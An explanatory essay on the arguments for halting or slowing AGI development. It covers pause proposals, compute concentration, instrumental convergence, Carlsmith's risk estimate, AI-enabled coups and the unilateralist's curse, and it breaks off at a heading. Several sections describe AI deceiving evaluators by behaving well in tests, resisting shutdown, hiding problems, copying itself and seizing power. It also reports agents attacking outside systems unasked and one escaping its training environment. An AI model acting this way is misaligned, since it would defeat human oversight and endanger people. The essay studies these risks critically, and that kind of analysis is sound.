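# The case for halting or slowing the development of artificial general intelligence

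## What is claimed and what a halt or slowdown would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people at nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that performs substantially better. A handful of companies are trying to build one or both. Many scientists, politicians and members of the public think they should not, or at least not yet and not at the present speed. Their argument is roughly that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what its developers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. A capable enough system that pursued something else could permanently take control away from people, or kill them. Opponents conclude that building AGI is dangerous even if the builder has good motives, and that restraint should bind everyone until someone can show that the work is safe.

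Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, stated the position most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped) builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. This warning is about superintelligence, but it bears on AGI because an AGI could do the work of AI researchers. AI systems that produce more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement) might then reach superintelligence within months or a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty also from MIRI, therefore proposes stopping the advance of AI before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research. Someone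 who doubts that AGI would lead to superintelligence in this way can accept the warning and still see little reason to hold back AGI.

The position does not require the book's near-certainty, either. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They want to bind every country because if only the cautious ones stopped, the others would carry on. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

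### How a frontier model is made, and who can make one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for its behavior. When it makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better.

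The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips process this material for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, partly by training it on selected examples and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones, alternating this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then add filters, web access and other software. They release the product either as a service that runs on their own machines or as an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone with enough hardware can run or modify. After release, they continue to monitor and update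 it.

Release comes late in this sequence, and a company can use a model internally without releasing it. A rule that covered only release would therefore let companies keep running the most capable systems internally. A cap on pre-training alone would still allow models to improve, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer on each question.

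The scarce input is computing power. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI gives a figure, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the final run is only a small part of what a leading company spends. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Costs have risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent nearly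 $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Few organizations can pay such sums. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five of the top developers in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. A company with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google,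 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The developers of open-weight models, notably Chinese companies, are behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, when a model from the Chinese company Z.ai led the open-weight models. So as of December 2026, perhaps five companies, all American or American-owned, can advance the frontier, and some others can follow within a year.

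### Two senses of "small groups"

People who object that small groups are gambling with everyone's future usually mean these few companies. They object partly to the danger and partly to the lack of consent, since a few thousand employees and their investors are making a decision that would affect eight billion people. The small number of companies also makes a halt easier to achieve, because there are few parties to persuade or regulate and their data centers are hard to hide.

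More people might be able to build dangerous AI later on, because algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, keeps lowering the amount of computing that a given capability requires. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A thousandfold drop would take a little over six years at the lowest rate and about twenty months at the highest. If the trend continued, small clusters that nobody monitors would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI, and in the extreme case a single consumer graphics chip would be enough.

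*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the rising cost of frontier AI with the falling cost of powerful AI. Where more performance is always useful, whoever can keep increasing their spending on computing stays ahead. Some dangers, however, depend on a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through key steps in making a weapon. Once a model passes that threshold, further improvement adds little to the harm. Many developers with modest budgets may reach it some years after the leading billion-dollar companies, whose continued lead would not reduce the danger.

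Some of this has already happened with running models, as distinct from building them. Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests, although the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Building models is harder, but imitation makes it easier. In "distillation", developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model that already exists, so it cannot advance the frontier. If the leading developers halted, imitators would have nothing newer to copy, though they could still improve their own methods.

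### From early warnings to company leaders

Warnings about machines surpassing their makers long predate the products of today's AI companies. Lawfare places the Yudkowsky and Soares book in a tradition that includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Those three books were about a future technology. The first widely noticed demand that companies stop work already under way came in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched.

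*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also said that decisions this consequential should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". They did not ask for an end to AI development in general.

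In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The statement does not include a call to stop or slow down, so someone could sign it and keep building frontier models without contradiction.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Both conditions must be met, so a technical solution that most people did not want would leave the prohibition in place. The Statement does not specify how to measure either condition. Its signatories describe it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for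 a global ban. Russell, in a comment that the Institute published with Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are fair, because the Statement would stop the development of superintelligence today but sets conditions for resuming it.

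Several leaders of AI companies publicly supported slowing down AI development in 2026. Early in the year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to the British peer Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In June, Anthropic warned that the industry needed a "brake pedal" for AI able to develop itself, according to Isidore (2026) in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because people could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI development and because a swarm of OpenAI's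 agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed that a slower pace was needed, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

American legislators were by then proposing stronger measures. Earlier that month, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Senator Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Representative Ro Khanna followed with a plan to outlaw self-improving AI.

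### What each proposal would stop

People often use "pause AI" to describe demands that differ in what they would stop, for how long, and what would end the restriction.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it | A proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | For good | Only repeal | Bernie Sanders |
| Conditional halt | Work that makes the most capable AI more capable | Possibly decades | Proof that stated conditions hold | Scher and colleagues |
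| Fixed pause | Training beyond a stated level | Months | The calendar | Future of Life Institute |
| Slowdown | Nothing outright; progress continues at a lower rate | While safety work lags behind | Safety work catching up | Amodei |
| Limit on a particular step | One activity, such as recursive self-improvement | Until rules exist | A regulator's approval | Ro Khanna |

Proposals don't always fit neatly into one category. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The scope of a ban also depends on its definitions. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines "superintelligence" to include any system that can "match or exceed" human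 cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most writers would call a system that only matches people an AGI. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, thinks today's models are already AGI. If so, the permanent ban might cover products now on sale.

The difficulty with a conditional halt is deciding when its condition has been met. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until the critical problems of alignment are solved. They would limit research into better algorithms as well as large training runs, because better algorithms would otherwise keep raising capability on the chips that remained legal. Existing AI would stay available. In November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a similar measure, an "indefinite pause" on the biggest training runs, according to The Next Web's *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier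 AI* (2026). Because it has no end date, this pause is effectively a halt. It would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would spend the time making them more secure.

A pause of fixed length avoids arguments about when to resume, but it ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem, so its value depends on what people do with the time. Amodei made the same point against the 2023 letter and applies it to his own plan, in which he hopes an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the danger. He states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had. He wants coordination first among companies in democracies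 and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. People who think superintelligence is lethal at any speed consider this too little, a complaint reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Some proposals would stop only the most dangerous part of AI development. Khanna's planned bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves, according to The Next Web's *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026). This would leave most uses of AI alone. But the ban would be hard to define because AI already helps to build its successors, and legislators would have to say at what point that help becomes self-improvement.

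### The main opposing positions

Some opponents think the risk is small because they expect alignment to be tractable or doubt that a misaligned system could overthrow humanity. Lawfare considers both questions open. Others accept that the risk is real but think developers can manage it by building carefully. This was Anthropic's policy from its founding, and Amodei still holds a slower version of it. A third group thinks restraint is undesirable because it would delay cures and economic growth or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. The investor Geoff Ralston replies in *Stop!* (2026) that specialized models can supply many of the benefits, and that finishing first is worth little if the result is catastrophic.

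Still others would welcome restraint but believe it infeasible. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. If so, that is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it doesn't reduce the danger. Hodak's objection to Hendrycks is partly that restraint is infeasible and partly that it is undesirable. He said that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", so a halt might be achievable but require more surveillance than many people would accept.

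## Why good intentions may not make the builder safe

A company may sincerely want its AI to benefit everyone and still build one that harms everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what would happen with today's methods. Their case has four premises:

1. A system's aims result from training. Nobody writes them by hand.
2. Training checks behavior only in the situations that it samples.
3. Survival, resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim.
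4. A system more capable than its makers may leave them no second attempt.

One premise of the argument is that a system's aims result from its training. An "aim" here is an outcome toward which a system's behavior consistently steers, so the system need not be conscious or dislike anyone. If training doesn't reliably give the system the aims its builder wants, a kind builder and a cruel one who use the same methods face the same danger. The rest of the argument covers why the builder might not notice the problem, why a wrong aim would do harm, and why nobody could repair the damage.

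### Aims that nobody wrote

When ordinary software misbehaves, engineers can look for the faulty line of code, but a neural network has only weights to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares call modern AIs "grown, not crafted" in *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of their book's online supplement. Many different sets of weights can score equally well in training. A company that rewards an assistant for answers that users rate highly might get a system that aims to tell users the truth, or one that aims to please them. Where users can't spot a pleasant falsehood, the system that aims to please scores at least as well as the truthful one.

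The book compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more offspring, which led to people who like sweet food and sex. People then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those tastes without producing offspring. Soares used this analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't give people hope. The worry is that a system can be helpful during training but pursue something else once it has more options.

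The analogy between evolution and machine learning is imperfect, because natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers can inspect, test and retrain a model. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI, but he still found the comparison "somewhat sobering".

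Developers can test a model in millions of situations, but they can't safely stage the most important one, in which it could successfully take control from people. A capable model may recognize an imitation of that situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions of the danger that some systems would know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with the wrong aim might then behave well during tests because good behavior gets it deployed.

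Carlsmith later criticized this part of the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He thinks that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Developers would not need a system whose aims are right in every conceivable situation. They would need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and they could narrow those by limiting what it is able to do. They could then use its labor to make the next generation safe. (Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, but he notes in a later talk that he wrote the essay before he did.)

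Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that methods that work while an AI is too weak to take over must also work the first time it is strong enough, and that developers can't practice for that. So the two sides disagree about how far good behavior carries over from ordinary situations to rare and dangerous ones, which is an empirical question that neither can settle by argument.

### Why different aims could lead to the same behavior

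The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most wrong aims would be harmful, because systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, a system that aims to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none after someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

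Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad aim. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to see that it ought to win. As Carlsmith points out, the thesis is only about what is possible, so intelligence and good aims might still tend to go together in practice.

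In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that formalize part of the intuition about power. They studied finite Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a fixed number of states. In each state, an agent chooses an action that leads to the next, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues looked for what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

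In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single final state, A, in which the agent is switched off. The right door keeps the agent on and leads to a hall from which it can reach any one of three other final states, B, C or D. For any reward function that makes A the best of the four, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D produces three other reward functions, each of which makes the right door the better choice. If all arrangements of the rewards count equally, staying on is therefore optimal in three quarters of cases.

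Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over reward functions. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* states is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The left door therefore leads to a power of 1/2 and the right door to 3/4.

Optimal agents don't always seek power. An appendix to the paper gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power of 3/4 and another to a state with power of 2/3, yet the action that leads to more power is not the one more likely to be optimal. These theorems also cover only optimal policies, and real systems make mistakes. But Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that similar tendencies appear in many decision-makers, optimal or not, that can be redirected toward different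 outcomes by changing a setting.

A bigger gap in the argument is that training may not produce a system that optimizes its reward function. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts power-seeking only "insofar as" trained systems optimize the reward function used to train them. A system might instead learn habits that earned reward in training without pursuing reward as such. Developers also choose reward functions deliberately, and try to find ones that make accepting shutdown the best option. The theorems therefore support the claim that power is useful for most aims, but they don't show that training will produce a system whose aims would lead it to seize power.

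A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. MIRI's answer in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in goal-oriented ways. This is plausible, since companies want systems that finish long tasks, and a system can hardly do that unless it keeps working toward a result when something gets in its way. The reviewer has since acknowledged that an experiment by Anthropic suggests models might be starting to want things.

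Amodei raised a different objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026. He wrote that the theory assumes an AI with one narrow goal, whereas real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence with a hundred aims has as much use for resources as one with a single aim. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, because a system that had also picked up ordinary human scruples might not take power even when it would be useful. Nobody knows whether such scruples would survive much more training in a much more capable system.

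### Why there might be no second attempt

People usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. Carlsmith explains why that might not work for AI by comparing it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. It could hide the problem, copy itself, or behave well for years until it no longer had to. An AI could also cause extinction without being hostile. Soares says that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

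This depends on the system being much more capable than its opponents. Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They note that in the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year. Carlsmith argues that computers have physical advantages over brains. A modern processor runs at around two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and a computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull.

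Neither consideration is decisive. Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily practice it millions of times. Carlsmith notes that some kinds of science need laboratories and physical experiments, which would slow down even a very intelligent system. He also doubts the popular argument that AI would dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

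The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise more thoroughly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, because a system that does brilliantly in a laboratory still has only the access that people give it. Organizations generally let a new technology handle important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to fail in many small ways that people could learn from. They think the story of a sudden takeover leaves out these steps.

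Their account fits hospitals and banks better than it fits AI companies. AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else does, give them access to powerful computers, and have them work on AI research, so the most capable system may get the most dangerous access first. It may also gain access that nobody granted. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI was then able to pause work on its most capable models, so this failure did leave a second attempt.

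Carlsmith expects more failures of this kind. He can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people contain them, after which governments might recall products or ban some systems. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and he thinks AI could follow a similar course. But he thinks this correction could fail if capability rises too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if people patch each failure without solving the underlying problem, so that the failures keep getting worse.

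### How likely is it?

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster, and even sympathetic readers have complained that their book doesn't justify that certainty. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it full of premises it doesn't fully explain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* points out that the book sometimes claims everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes leaves out the part about techniques. The reviewer is quite sympathetic to the qualified claim but finds the steps from it to the unqualified one dubious. The qualified claim supports a halt until better techniques exist, while the unqualified one supports a permanent ban.

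Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, replies to critics that the book's title could be true even if most of its arguments are bad. This is logically correct, but a reader who rejects the arguments needs some other reason to believe the title.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of the danger by breaking it into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

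| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
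| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but it depends heavily on the inputs. With low and high guesses for each premise, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He has never treated these figures as measurements. He warned that his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI, which might push his estimate up, and that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong.

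Some people object that this method gives too low an answer. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the objection is to the numbers people supply. Most of us are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80% will get at most 26% from six premises and 7% from twelve, however good the evidence is. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People also find it hard to imagine how much the earlier premises, if true, should change their estimates of the later ones. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, the next step toward disaster would look far more likely than it does now.

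Carlsmith discusses these problems and accepts that they could affect his estimate. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is weak reassurance because, as he admits, he already had the longer version in mind. He also points out that using fewer premises can bias the answer upward by hiding how many things must go wrong. Because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, he treated the product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

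The estimate is also dated. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", and companies are spending billions of dollars to build systems that can plan and act. Treating the first two rows of the table as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives a product of about 10%. The other numbers should probably change too. He put the difficulty of alignment at 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and that reason for optimism is gone if such systems arrive decades earlier. On the other hand, researchers now have real systems to study, which they mostly lacked in 2021.

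### If the system obeys

If the developers succeed in making the system do what it is told, the danger then comes from whoever gives the orders.

People who try to seize power have always needed help. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow him, and a president who wants to cancel an election needs officials who will carry out the order. Any of them can refuse, and some often do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and about systems that others trust but that someone inside a company or government has given secret loyalties. They also worry that a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons at a level nobody else could match.

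Unlike in the argument from misalignment, the danger here depends on the intentions of whoever ends up in command. Even if the builder has no wish to rule anyone, a government could take over the company, a spy could steal the weights, or an engineer could tamper with the training. Chief executives also get replaced, and enormous power may change the ones who stay. Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people, so this risk is additional.

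Company leaders accept that the danger exists. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman, of OpenAI, named loss of alignment and concentration of power as the two things that could derail AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI commits itself to empowering people widely instead of concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. It also argues that competition between developers helps to prevent such concentration. Competition may do so, but having more developers also creates more chances for someone to build a misaligned system.

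The risk of concentrated power is a weaker reason for a halt than the risk of misalignment. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful systems. None of these measures requires a halt. A badly designed halt could also entrench whoever had the best systems when it began. The risk of concentrated power is a stronger reason to slow down, because these safeguards don't exist yet and institutions need time to put them in place.

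On November 30, 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A perfectly aligned AI should want people to stay in control if that is what they want, but people who can't follow what a system is doing can't independently check that it is aligned. Even if the system asked for permission at every step, the permission would mean little because nobody could judge the request. People would remain in charge only as long as the system kept deferring to them.

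Some people would not mind this, since they might prefer the decisions of a truly benevolent system to those of politicians. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people should always keep power, and he thinks that sharing it with AI might eventually be right. But he doesn't want people to lose power without choosing to, before they understand what is at stake. OpenAI draws a narrower conclusion than proponents of a halt. It would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control, but it also considers continuing to build smarter AI imperative. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could loosen as their safety methods improved. Constantin notes that the company hasn't said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

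### Whether careful builders can make the risk small

Amodei gives the most direct reply to these arguments. He objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the size of the risk depends on choices. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. No choice brings the risk to zero, but he thinks good ones can make it "very small". Carefully built AI could also help defend against AI that others built carelessly.

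Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, and the argument from misalignment doesn't require it to be. Its proponents think choices matter so much that builders should choose to stop. They disagree with Amodei about whether today's methods, carefully applied, are good enough or could become so in the time available. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't think they will do the same for superintelligence.

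Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the risk could become very small, but thinks this would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so he concludes that American companies probably can't make the risk very small without an international agreement. If he is right, a careful builder could do everything Amodei recommends and still not have enough time to learn how to align a superintelligence.

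The mathematician Olle Häggström compares frontier AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour isn't enough and the driver needs to stop. The comparison works only if the driver can't see any better at the lower speed. Amodei argues for continuing slowly because developers learn to control strong models by studying them. Häggström's case for stopping would be weaker if each new model reliably showed warning signs before the next became dangerous, and much stronger if a model could hide those signs.

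In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares and told investors of a market worth $30 trillion. He doubts that an industry in that position should regulate itself. Amodei acknowledges part of this difficulty: Anthropic's strategy of setting an example of responsible practice that other companies feel pressure to copy works better when Anthropic leads, but a company that leads also speeds up the field. His evidence that the strategy works is mostly his own experience of recruiting. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become more interested in it.

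Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Even if the company keeps that promise, it decides for itself when the condition has been met, using its own tests and its own view of how much risk is acceptable. A rival with the same evidence and equally good intentions might be more optimistic and carry on.

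## Models of several groups deciding separately

When several developers could each build AGI and each decides alone whether that is wise, it gets built if the most optimistic of them thinks it should be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse and show that it leads groups to act too often, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good.

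One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but almost nobody had. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the number of actors matters

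Suppose that N people can each launch a project whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each person sees V plus an error and launches the project if the resulting estimate is above zero. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. A person holds back when the error is no larger than −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, everyone holds back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that someone acts is

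1 − F(−V)^N.

Let V be −1, so that the project is harmful, and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, in which about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. A single actor then makes the mistake only about one time in six. The chance that somebody makes it rises quickly with the number of actors:

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
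| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is biased. The average of the twenty estimates would almost certainly be negative, but the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Underestimates don't block good projects in the same way, because a good project goes ahead if even one actor recognizes its value.

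The formula does not determine whether V is negative for AGI, so someone who expects AGI to be good for the world can accept all of the mathematics. But the formula weakens the argument that a halt is unnecessary if developers mean well, because a mistake becomes more likely with each additional developer.

### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share what they know. If five of them pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of launching the project in the example would fall from 58% to about 1%. But sharing takes time and trust, and the information may be dangerous to spread. People also keep disagreeing after they have all seen the same evidence.

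An actor who can't talk to the others can still take them into account. Bidders in an auction protect themselves by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, an actor can ask what would probably be true if everyone else had decided against the project. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when both the true value and the errors follow standard normal distributions. Two actors should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four should act only if it is above 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone mistakenly goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. A project with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. However, real people rarely know how many others are in their position, and they can't put a number on the value of AGI.

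A third remedy relies less on the actors' reasoning. They keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. In the five-actor example, a majority vote would approve the harmful project only about 3% of the time. Even an arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides would bring the chance back down to 16%.

Some people never acquired the ability to launch the project because they thought it was a bad idea, so a vote among those who can launch it leaves out many of the doubters. For AGI, a vote among the leading companies would leave out such doubters and nearly everyone else the decision affects. National laws only partly solve this problem, because the decision then depends on the most permissive country instead of the most optimistic company.

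### Where AGI differs from the model

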